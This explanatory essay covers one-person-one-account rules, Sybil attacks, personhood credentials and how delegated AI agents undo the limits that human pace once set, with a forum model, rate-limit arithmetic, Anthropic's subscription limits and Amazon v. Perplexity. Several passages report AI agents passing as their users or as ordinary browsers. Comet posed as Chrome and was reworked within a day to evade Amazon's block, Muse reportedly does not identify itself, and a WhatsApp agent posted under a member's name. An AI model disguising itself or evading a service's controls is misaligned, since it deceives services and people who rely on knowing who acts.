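# One-person-one-account rules when AI agents act for verified people

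## Why online services count people by counting accounts

A one-person-one-account rule is a condition that an online service sets at sign-up: each person may hold one account, or some other small, fixed number. Review sites, social networks, ticket sellers and government consultation portals rely on such rules because they can see accounts but not the people who hold them. If the rule holds, a count of accounts is a count of people. Limiting accounts has also limited activity, because one person can write only so many reviews or make so many purchases in a day. AI agents, meaning AI systems that browse, post or buy online with little step-by-step direction, can weaken that limit on activity even when the count of people is still correct. A person can pass every identity check, open the one account allowed, and have an agent do more through it than the person could do alone.

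### What an account is evidence of

A new account shows that a person or program filled in a form and passed whatever checks the service ran. A later login shows that the visitor knows the password or holds the right phone. Neither shows that two accounts belong to different people. Donath described this gap in *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* (1998), a study of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Offline, a person has one body and therefore one identity, but online, some claim, a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create".

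For much of what people do online, the gap between accounts and people is harmless, and pseudonyms protect those who have reason to hide. The gap matters when a service allocates something per person, and influence is the clearest example. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, bots generated nearly 18 million of them. *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (DiResta, 2026) finds the same one-person-one-vote logic in restaurant reviews, where an average rating means little if the owner wrote half the ratings.

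Free trials, computing credits and products for beta testers also depend on each person having one account, since the company means each person to claim only one. So do concert tickets, which scalpers buy up under many names. Bans depend on the rule too, since they do little if a banned person can easily return under a new account. Advertisers pay to reach people, but by Meta's own estimate, roughly 10% of its monthly active accounts are duplicates and about another 4% are false. Porcelli (2026) cites these figures in *Clear Human Web* to show that counting readers is not the same as counting persons.

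A service needs a limit on accounts per person that it can enforce, but that limit can be higher than one. Adler and colleagues point out that a website could allow each person three verified accounts, unlinked to one another, and still curb abuse.

### Sybil attacks and Douceur's result

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single party gains influence or resources by posing as many. The term dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined peer-to-peer systems, networks in which ordinary computers store files and do work for one another without a central server. Such a system guards against loss by keeping copies of a file on several machines. If these are really one machine under several names, a dishonest owner can destroy every copy. Douceur therefore distinguished entities (the actual machines) from identities (the names they present), and asked when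 a participant can be sure that two identities belong to two entities.

He concluded that, in practice, a service can rely on each account matching one person only when a trusted authority vouches for the match. Without such an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or accept those whom existing members vouch for.

A test has to demand something that one machine could not do twice at the same time. Douceur's example is the puzzle of finding an input that a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns into a number ending in *n* binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking a solution takes a single calculation. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ machines. If the weakest machine is an old laptop, a server a hundred times as powerful can get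 a hundred identities. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and get an unlimited number of identities.

Vouching works no better. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted when honest participants do not coordinate their tests, because it can show a different name to each group of *q* participants. With 1,000 honest participants and a threshold of 50 vouchers, it can divide them into 20 groups and get 20 identities accepted.

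To rule all this out, every participant would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required to accept an identity would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

The proofs are about computers and apply to people on websites only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Douceur opened his paper with Donath's sentence about personas, and time and energy are the resources a person spends on extra ones. He also noticed that the trusted authority need not look like an authority. One storage system of the period identified machines partly by their network addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. Douceur warned that designers who rely on such an arrangement can lose their security through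 a seemingly unrelated change. A website that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies in the same way.

Researchers have since looked for substitutes for a central authority, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews several of them. SybilGuard and SybilRank map who is connected to whom and assume that fake identities have few links to honest ones, but attacks at the edge of the network defeat some methods of this kind. Other schemes make identities harder to get, for instance by requiring people to attend "pseudonym parties" in person. Where new names remain easy to get, communities have reason to distrust every newcomer.

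### Three assumptions about the person behind the account

A service that counts people by counting accounts assumes that each account belongs to a different person. This assumption fails in a Sybil attack, in which one attacker controls many accounts.

Counting people by their accounts also assumes that each person acts at human speed. People need time to read and type, and they sleep and get bored. Much of the web depends on this without any written rule. Many services set rate limits, which cap how many actions one account, address or person may take in a period. But even a site with no cap on comments has had one in practice, because hardly anyone writes three hundred in an afternoon. Adler and colleagues observe that reliance on human labour has also limited the scale and quality of deceptive campaigns.

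Finally, the service assumes that the same human will bear the consequences of how the account is used. A ban or a bad rating deters misconduct because it affects the person responsible. Recognition can also encourage good behavior. Donath saw people on Usenet spend enormous effort answering strangers' questions, partly because readers came to know their names.

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. A verified person may have exactly one account and still run it faster than any human could. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of Sybil attacks, argues that systems that verify people restrict the creation of new identities but not how much influence an identity can gather once inside.

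### What has stood in for a person

No general authority vouches for people, so services have relied on other evidence. Porcelli writes that for most of the web's history, sites counted each network address as one user. But whole offices can share an address, as do users of the anonymity network Tor, and an attacker can switch addresses at will. Email addresses are even weaker evidence, since anyone can create several in a few minutes.

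Phone numbers looked scarcer, so services text a code and assume that whoever enters it has a phone. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what it costs to get round this check, based on a year of data on vendors who sell text-message verifications. The average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, where a thousand would cost about $100. Not every purchased number works. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Requiring a phone number therefore makes extra accounts more expensive, but in some countries only slightly.

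Requiring a payment card adds a different kind of cost to opening an account. Adler and colleagues object that people can use virtual cards to get around card checks, that paid subscriptions burden poorer users most, and that a fee does not stop abuse that earns more than the fee.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to read warped letters or pick out pictures, test for a human ability rather than for something the visitor has. They never showed that two solvers were different people. They made automation expensive until bots began passing the puzzles to paid workers, for as little as one dollar per thousand in 2010, according to Porcelli. One program now passes every challenge in Google's reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which proposes new puzzles, calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for capable agents. As Adler and colleagues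 note, many services only wanted to make abuse unprofitable. Cheaper AI makes that harder too, and making the puzzles more difficult shuts out more people.

Identity documents come closest to evidence of a distinct person, but they reveal far more than the service needs. A forum that only needs to know whether someone has registered before ends up holding their name, birth date and photograph. Requiring documents also excludes the roughly 850 million people who have no official identification. Criminals can fool remote checks with realistic AI-generated selfies of somebody holding a driving licence, or buy photographs of real people with their passports.

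### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a digital credential certifying that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not received one from that issuer before. It is meant to establish this without the rest of an identity check. The issuer might be a government, a company or a non-profit organisation.

The definition has two requirements. The first is that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer has to check for earlier enrolment, and the credential must either expire or require the holder to re-authenticate regularly, so that a stolen or transferred one does not stay useful for long. The second requirement is privacy. The holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can link those pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

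To enrol, a woman might show a government issuer her tax number. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that number and marks it as used, without recording which credential it led to. Her phone generates a secret key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. Other issuers might rely on a passport, an iris scan or vouching by people already enrolled.

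Later she signs up for a forum that accepts the credential. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. The forum learns that she is on the list, but not which entry is hers.

That alone would let her sign up a hundred times. To prevent it, the phone also computes a nullifier, a number derived from her credential and the identity of the service:

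nullifier = f(credential secret, service)

The same secret and the same forum always give the same number, called a nullifier, so a second sign-up produces a number the forum already has on file. The forum cannot work out the secret from the number. The same secret gives a different number at a dating site, and the two sites cannot tell that their numbers belong to one person. Designers of electronic cash used the same kind of device to stop people spending a digital coin twice. By storing nullifiers, a service can cap accounts or actions per credential and refuse a credential whose holder it has banned, without knowing the holder's name.

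A cap per credential only approximates a cap per person. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, to protect choice and avoid concentrating power. If a service accepts three issuers, someone enrolled with all three can open three accounts. They accept this because, they argue, three accounts do far less damage than a hundred.

Their 2024 paper is a proposal, and parts of the field have advanced since then. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the security goals and gives efficient constructions that meet them. World, a company that enrols people by scanning their irises, counts about 18 million verified people. Every European Union member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, which Porcelli would use as the starting point for anonymous tokens. In a US survey that DiResta, a co-author of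 the 2024 paper, ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use proof-of-personhood credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would for social media.

All these schemes check that a person enrolled. When someone presents the credential, the service learns that the visitor controls the secret, but not who or what is operating the account. Porcelli says explicitly that his own tokens show that a person vouches for the browser or program. They do not show that this person is the one reading.

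### Acting for a person and acting as a person

An AI agent can use the standing of the person it acts for, its principal, either openly as an agent or by passing as that person. Engineers had terms for this difference before AI agents became common, because ordinary software also makes requests for its users. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one access token for another, uses "delegation" for the first and "impersonation" for the second.

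Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and identifies itself to the service as someone else's representative. The token can name both parties, and the standard defines a field for the acting party that can also record a chain of delegations. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the principal, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from that person.

Impersonation in this technical sense can be legitimate and tightly limited. The system that issues the token may restrict it to certain actions, a short period or a single use. An agent that has its principal's password can usually do whatever the account can do, and no issuer has agreed to that access. Passing a verified account or credential to an agent without telling the service is a handover, and a personhood check at sign-up does not prevent it. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that forbids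 members to let AI conduct their conversations. If a member brings in an agent after signing up, the site has to infer this from clues such as activity at all hours. Adler and colleagues would let people use a credential to vouch for an agent that declares itself, which is delegation.

DiResta describes a group chat she belonged to in which a member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account, and the agent replied to a thread under his name. It wrote noticeably differently from him, and when someone asked, it immediately admitted it was a bot. The moderator removed it and made the group humans-only.

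## How delegated agents break the three assumptions

The load on a service, meaning the number of actions it has to handle in a day, is a product of three quantities:

daily load = people × accounts per person × actions per account per day

A one-person-one-account rule limits each person to one account, but often only the person's time and attention limit how much they do with it. Those limits no longer bind someone who delegates to an agent.

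If a forum has 10,000 verified members, each with one account and posting at most five times a day, it carries at most 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 posts a day. If 1% of the members let agents post for them 500 times a day, or about once every three minutes, those 100 accounts would write 50,000 posts a day. The other 9,900 members would write at most 49,500. The forum would then carry up to 99,500 posts a day, with 100 people responsible for about half of them. Every member would still have only one account and would pass a repeated identity check.

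The agents' share of posts depends on the fraction *p* of members who delegate and on *k*, the number of posts an agent writes for each one that an ordinary member writes:

agents' share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

In the forum, *k* is 100, so the share reaches half when *p* is 1/101, just under 1%. The table gives the share for other values, with everyone else still posting five times a day.

| Members who delegate | Agents post 50 times a day | 500 times a day | 5,000 times a day |
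|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, and real forums may not match them. They show that a very small minority is enough when its agents are fast, and that moderately fast agents have the same effect once delegation is common.

### A correct count that no longer limits influence

The forum still resists Sybil attacks, in that the 10,000 names on its membership list belong to 10,000 different people. But the list is no longer evidence that no member can take up much more of the conversation than any other.

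To write 50,000 posts a day at five per account, an attacker relying on fake accounts would have needed 10,000 of them, as many as the forum has members. The 100 delegating members produce the same number of posts from accounts they are entitled to hold. A member who reads 200 randomly chosen posts a day will now see about 100 from those accounts.

How much this matters depends on what the service counts. A poll that accepts one vote per account is safe because a member who acts faster still has only one vote. Posts, reviews, comments and purchases have no built-in limit. Votes on individual posts fall in between. Each account can vote only once on each post, but an agent can vote on every post in the forum, while most people vote on a handful. Adler and colleagues therefore combine counting people with rate limits on each credential.

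### Rate limits at two speeds

A rate limit set for human speed fits agents badly, even though rate limits are the obvious tool for controlling actions per account. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, gives the example of ordering a pizza online. A person might make five clicks, with one request every ten seconds. An agent in a data centre could make all five requests in one second. The person gets the same pizza and the pizzeria handles the same number of requests, but they arrive about fifty times as fast.

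Suppose the pizzeria's website enforces the human pace by allowing each account one request every ten seconds. The rule blocks the honest agent after its first request, although that agent needs only five all day. An agent that waits ten seconds between requests and runs all day can make 8,640 without breaking the rule. If the website raises the limit to five requests a second so that the honest agent can finish, an agent that runs all day can make 432,000.

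The limit fails in both directions because it relied on a link between how fast people act and how much they do in a day. Someone who clicked every ten seconds would stop after a few minutes, once they had ordered the pizza or lost interest, so a limit on bursts was also a rough limit on the day's total. An agent's speed is not a reliable guide to its total activity, so the service has to decide separately how fast an account may act and how much it may do altogether.

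Detecting automation also doesn't settle which requests should get through. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that an assistant booking concert tickets does not differ meaningfully from the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand, and that for a website "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". This is persuasive for a single booking but less so for the whole sale. Ticket queues were tolerable partly because most people would not refresh a page all night, whereas their assistants will.

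A server that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200 must drop some, even if it cannot tell wanted requests from unwanted ones. Dropping them at random keeps the site running but turns away wanted visitors too. Slowing everyone down has a similar drawback. A limit on login attempts, for example, hinders both criminals who try stolen passwords in bulk and people who have forgotten their own.

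### Why limits on addresses fail too

Many visitors never log in, so websites also set limits by network address and have to guess how many people share each one. In an example from Cloudflare, a website assumes that each visitor needs no more than ten requests a second. If an address appears to belong to a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through its own machines, the website might allow it 100 requests a second.

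Agents make the guess much harder. An agent that runs on an AI company's servers reaches the website from the company's addresses rather than its user's home. If 1,000 people's agents share one such address, 20 of them ordering pizza in the same second would use up the allowance of 100 requests a second, and the other 980 would have to wait. The website could instead allow the address ten requests a second for each user, or 10,000 in total. But one malicious user could then send nearly all 10,000, and the traffic would just look like a busy address within its limit.

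Websites can try to distinguish visitors who share an address by fingerprinting them, which means combining details such as browser version and device type into a profile. This works because people's machines differ. Agents on one platform run the same software on the same hardware, so their fingerprints look alike, and Cloudflare expects that telling honest users from malicious ones will become harder. Cloudflare usually responds to an attack by blocking further requests from the source. If the source is an agent platform, the block can shut out all of the platform's honest customers.

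TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, suggests that automated traffic is concentrated in some countries. In June 2026, bots made 76.6% of web requests in Singapore, which has many data centres, and 11.8% in Mexico. The browser name that a visitor's software reports does little to distinguish bots from people, since it was Chrome for 78.6% of bot traffic and 68.3% of human traffic.

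Fingerprinting can also block people by mistake. VPN users are more likely to be blocked, and a browser's reading mode can change a fingerprint enough to stop a page from loading. If such measures become less effective, Cloudflare expects more websites to require an account before showing any content. That would let the sites identify visitors again, but like the forum at the start, they would have one account per person and no limit on what each account does.

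### Subscriptions priced for people

Companies that sell AI models have run into the same problem with their own subscriptions. Anthropic sells individuals flat-price monthly subscriptions to its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), it priced these plans for a person who opens a chat window, types a question and reads the reply. An agent doesn't pause to read, so it can send its next request at once.

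Anthropic already limited how much a subscriber could use in any five-hour period. A week holds nearly 34 such periods. A programmer who works eight hours a day, five days a week, would use about ten of them, while an agent left running could use them all. The limit therefore unintentionally allowed a subscriber who ran an agent continuously more than three times as much use as one who worked full time.

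In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits on 28 August. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that the company said it was doing so because some users were running Claude around the clock, mostly through its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect 5% of users. Developers complained that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done.

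The weekly limits did not end the strain. By early 2026 many subscribers were using their plans to power OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent continuously and can answer messages, browse and manage a calendar. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering such third-party tools under flat-rate subscriptions and told users to pay for that use separately. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". To soften the change, Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit that they could claim from 3 to 17 April, according to its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*.

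The Next Web estimates that a single OpenClaw agent's usage over a full day would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at the rates Anthropic charges developers. The most expensive plan in its comparison cost $200 a month, so one day's use could be worth 5 to 25 times the monthly fee. That is probably an extreme case. Developer rates are not Anthropic's own costs, and the weekly limits should have stopped a subscriber from keeping this up for long. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* gives a more modest comparison, in which a $20 subscription could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars at developer rates.

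The April rule was about more than human pace. It separated Anthropic's own tools from other people's, rather than people from agents, since subscriptions still covered Claude Code, which is also an agent. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's rival OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. The weekly limits are better evidence about human pace because they apply to a subscriber's total use, whichever tool produces it.

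Anthropic has kept adjusting the rules. In May 2026 it planned to readmit third-party agents under a monthly credit with a hard cap. It then paused that plan, and a 15 June update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* told users that third-party apps would, for now, still draw on their ordinary subscription limits. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page, which forbids outside developers to route requests through subscribers' credentials. Perhaps the company means to tolerate subscribers who connect a tool themselves but not businesses built on such connections. The same page states that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage".

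As of late November 2026, Anthropic's $100-a-month Max plan had a five-hour limit, a weekly limit across all models and a separate weekly limit for Fable, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic reserves the right in *What is the Max plan?* to add further limits to manage capacity and give all users fair access.

Anthropic can measure and price the computing each subscriber uses, but a forum has no such measure of the burden that extra posts create. Storing one more post costs the forum almost nothing. Most of the burden of 50,000 extra posts falls on the members who have to read past them.

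### Reputation for conduct nobody chose

A reputation is useful if people can learn from an account's past behaviour about the person who will use it next. Both this use and the deterrent effect of a bad rating assume that the person chose the recorded behaviour.

Cloudflare's pizza order shows how that link weakens. Someone who orders by hand deliberately picks the restaurant, chooses the pizza and enters the card number. An agent receives an instruction such as "order me a pizza" and has to infer the rest. Cloudflare's prompt had to specify delivery to its office in Austin, because the agent was running in a data centre elsewhere and could not otherwise have known where "nearby" was. Without that detail, the agent might have placed an order that nobody would collect, and the pizzeria would then have held the missed order against a customer who never chose that restaurant.

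A person watching the screen could have caught the mistake at one request every ten seconds, but at five requests a second, the order goes through before anyone can read the first page. A bad rating still has some effect, because the customer can give the agent better instructions or require it to ask before paying. But the rating now punishes careless supervision, while other businesses that see it will take it as a sign of a dishonest customer.

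Speed also distorts good reputations. Many forums award points for posts that other members like. In the example above, a delegating member has 100 times as many chances to earn points as anyone else, so the member may end up with the highest score even if readers like the agent's posts far less often. Newcomers who take the score as a sign of long and patient participation will be wrong, and they have no way to find out if the member handed over the account without telling the forum.

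### What bot traffic figures leave out

The figure cited most often for how much of this is already happening comes from Cloudflare's web traffic data, in which bots overtook people in June 2026. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% people. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected this until late 2027 and credited AI agents with bringing it forward, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. He also called the data rough and said that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing.

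Cloudflare's June figure for bot traffic does not show how much delegated agents use services that admit verified people. Bots include crawlers, which copy pages for a company, for example to build a search index or train a model, as well as delegated agents, which each act for one person, often through that person's account. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out that the figure also covers only requests for web pages and leaves out apps, video and email.

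People still make most web requests overall. TechnologyChecker puts bots' share at 35.49% for July to September 2026, its latest full quarter, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Its provisional figure for September alone is 36.15%, but bots' share jumped about two points on a single day that month, in the United States, Germany and Singapore at once. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, and recommends quoting the quarterly figure.

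Very little of the AI portion appears to come from agents acting on request. Cloudflare sorts AI crawling by purpose, and in the same quarter it assigned 47.62% to training and 3.66% to "User Action", its label for visits triggered by a user's request. The 3.66% is hard to interpret because Anthropic's tool for fetching pages at a user's request made 5.72% of all requests from verified bots in September, which seems too many if user requests account for so little of AI crawling. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and Cloudflare may well put some user-directed tools in other categories.

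An agent that works inside its owner's browser, on the owner's laptop, is even harder to count. Its requests come from a home IP address with an ordinary browser fingerprint, so Cloudflare may record it as a person. All these figures also count requests, which are a poor measure of influence. A crawler that copied the forum's entire archive overnight, without writing any posts, could make more requests than the 100 delegated accounts make in a month.

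## Requiring the person to act in person

Some services have reason to refuse an agent even if it is slow, honest and fully authorised. In the forum example, the harm came from volume, because 100 members' agents wrote half the posts. On a dating site, a single message can do harm if the reader wrongly believes that her match wrote it, and a cap on messages wouldn't prevent that. One response is to require verified people to do certain things themselves, whatever they have authorised their agents to do.

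### Why a user's permission may not be enough

The argument for this rule depends on whether other people rely on the account holder having acted in person. If a woman asks an agent to sort her photographs, her permission is enough, because nobody else depends on her having done it herself. But universities and employers read an exam grade as evidence of what the candidate can do. If an agent answered the questions, the grade is evidence about the agent instead, and it misleads those who rely on it even if the candidate consented.

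Someone on a dating site likewise gives up evenings and shares private things with a person they think they are getting to know. Only they can agree to talk to an agent instead, and they can't make that choice if the agent is undisclosed. In a debate, a member may spend an hour arguing with an agent without persuading any person. The moderator of DiResta's group chat, who removed a member's agent and made the group humans-only, seems to have taken a similar view.

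Voting is harder to classify. An agent that casts one vote for one voter keeps the count correct, but an election is supposed to collect the voters' own judgements. If many voters leave the choice to agents built on the same few models, the result will partly reflect those models' leanings. Some countries let voters appoint a proxy, but the law restricts who may serve as one.

The case for requiring people to act in person doesn't apply to paying an electricity bill. It may not apply to everything on a dating site either. The site could let agents propose times for a first meeting but require members to write their own messages. The rule is easiest to defend when the service specifies exactly which acts people must do themselves.

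### What a check shows, and for how long

Terms of service are the easiest tool to use. A user who accepts them promises not to use an agent, which gives the service grounds to close the account or sue if they do. The service knows that whoever opened the account clicked "agree", but it can't tell who is typing after that. The promise still influences people who mean to keep it, and it gives the service a rule to cite when it confronts a company that makes agents.

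A fresh biometric check at each important act gives better evidence. In a common design, the service sends the user's phone a random number. The user presents a fingerprint or face, and if it matches one stored on the phone, the phone signs the number with a secret key that stays on the device. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old signature. The signature shows that the registered phone took part and that someone passed its biometric check a few seconds ago, but not who, since the phone does the matching itself and may hold more than one person's prints.

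A minute later, that person may have left an agent to carry on in the same session. The service can narrow the gap by asking again at every post and having the phone sign the text as well:

signature = sign(device key, random number, text of the post)

The approval then covers only that post, but the service still cannot tell whether the person wrote the text, read an agent's draft carefully or touched the sensor without looking. Approval may be all the service needs for a payment, and perhaps for a vote, but it is not enough for an exam answer or a love letter, where it matters who composed the text.

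Repeated checks restore some of the old limit on how much one person can post. If each check takes five seconds, a forum member who posts five times a day spends 25 seconds a day on checks. A member whose agent posts 500 times a day spends about 42 minutes touching a sensor, which is tedious but far quicker than writing 500 posts.

Some services ask for a selfie instead and compare it with a photograph on file. Adler and colleagues urge standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks that have no second safeguard, because AI makes them easier to fool. They also argue that AI systems cannot convincingly mimic people offline, which is a reason to have people sit exams and vote in person. An invigilator watches from start to finish, so the evidence covers the whole exam. However, everyone has to travel, or, if the exam moves online, candidates have to let a stranger film them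 at home.

A device check, or attestation, requires less of the user. The maker of a phone or computer vouches that a request comes from genuine hardware, sometimes with approved software. The service learns about the machine at that moment, but not who is operating it, then or later. An agent working in the browser on its owner's laptop may well pass. Cloudflare objects to attestation for a different reason, that it can shut out people with older devices. It proposes that under any new method of control, anyone should still be able to reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

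### Telling a member from the member's agent

Unlike a fingerprint check, behavioural detection can continue throughout a session. Cloudflare describes the inputs as signals that a visitor's device has to send, such as its network address, signals that it chooses to send, such as the browser's name, and things the server observes, such as the time of the request. The service uses these to estimate how likely it is that a program is acting. An hour of human-looking activity is evidence that a person was acting during that hour, but the next message may still come from an agent.

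Adler and colleagues concede that a service may struggle to notice a handover made after sign-up. They suggest looking for accounts that are active at all hours. This should catch the forum's busiest agents, but it will miss a dating-site member whose agent writes four messages each evening, which the site's rule is meant to prevent. They also warn that behavioural filters, including CAPTCHAs and anomaly detectors, are often not robust to highly capable AI.

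That warning has already proved true for CAPTCHAs, but detection has worked better against particular products. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to the AI company Perplexity, says that in August 2025 Amazon recognised shopping activity by Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, although Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, which Amazon says also does not identify itself while browsing.

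These episodes show that a large company can recognise a well-known agent, at least for a while. They do not yield error rates, and a service needs those before it starts closing accounts. If a fraction *p* of members delegate, and a detector flags a fraction *s* of those members and a fraction *f* of everyone else, then:

share of flagged accounts that really use agents = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of the forum's 10,000 members delegate to agents, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 members who use agents and 99 who do not, so more than half of the accusations are false. For 90% of accusations to be correct, the forum would have to cut false alarms to about one in a thousand honest members. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises wherever few members delegate.

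### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit over Comet has become the main legal test of whether an AI agent needs only the user's permission to access a service or the service's permission as well.

The dispute began with an earlier product. According to Kaba, in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed, each used for many people. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In 2025 Amazon found Comet logging in to customers' own accounts instead.

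Amazon demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Kaba argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and complained that disguising it made it harder for Amazon to manage such risks.

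Perplexity called the demand bullying and, according to CX Dive, accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's motives may well be mixed, since a customer who sends an agent skips the pages Amazon designed to sell things, but that doesn't make its security complaint false.

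Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's view that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

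On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On her reading, the service's permission was necessary. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal.

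A precedent for this was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords. According to Mondaq, no court had previously applied that approach to AI agents.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect. On 4 August a three-judge panel threw the order out, agreeing with Perplexity that only Comet's users accessed Amazon's servers.

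The panel's reasoning depended on how the software works, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes this. Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads pages from Amazon like any other browser. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entering Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the law applies to persons, that the assistant is a tool, and that the user is the person who gains access. The California claim failed for the same reason.

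The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The panel decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, but left open whether Amazon could forbid its customers to use an agent there, so the ruling does not establish that the user's permission is enough. According to a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users. The panel also limited its holding to Comet's assistant and the evidence before it. An agent that logs in from its operator's own servers might fare worse, because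 the operator's machines would then contact Amazon directly.

In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes the remaining trade-off. If websites can create legal barriers just by writing terms, people may become liable for everyday browsing without knowing it. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman asks why the law should not back them. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. Amazon might also win on grounds other than hacking law.

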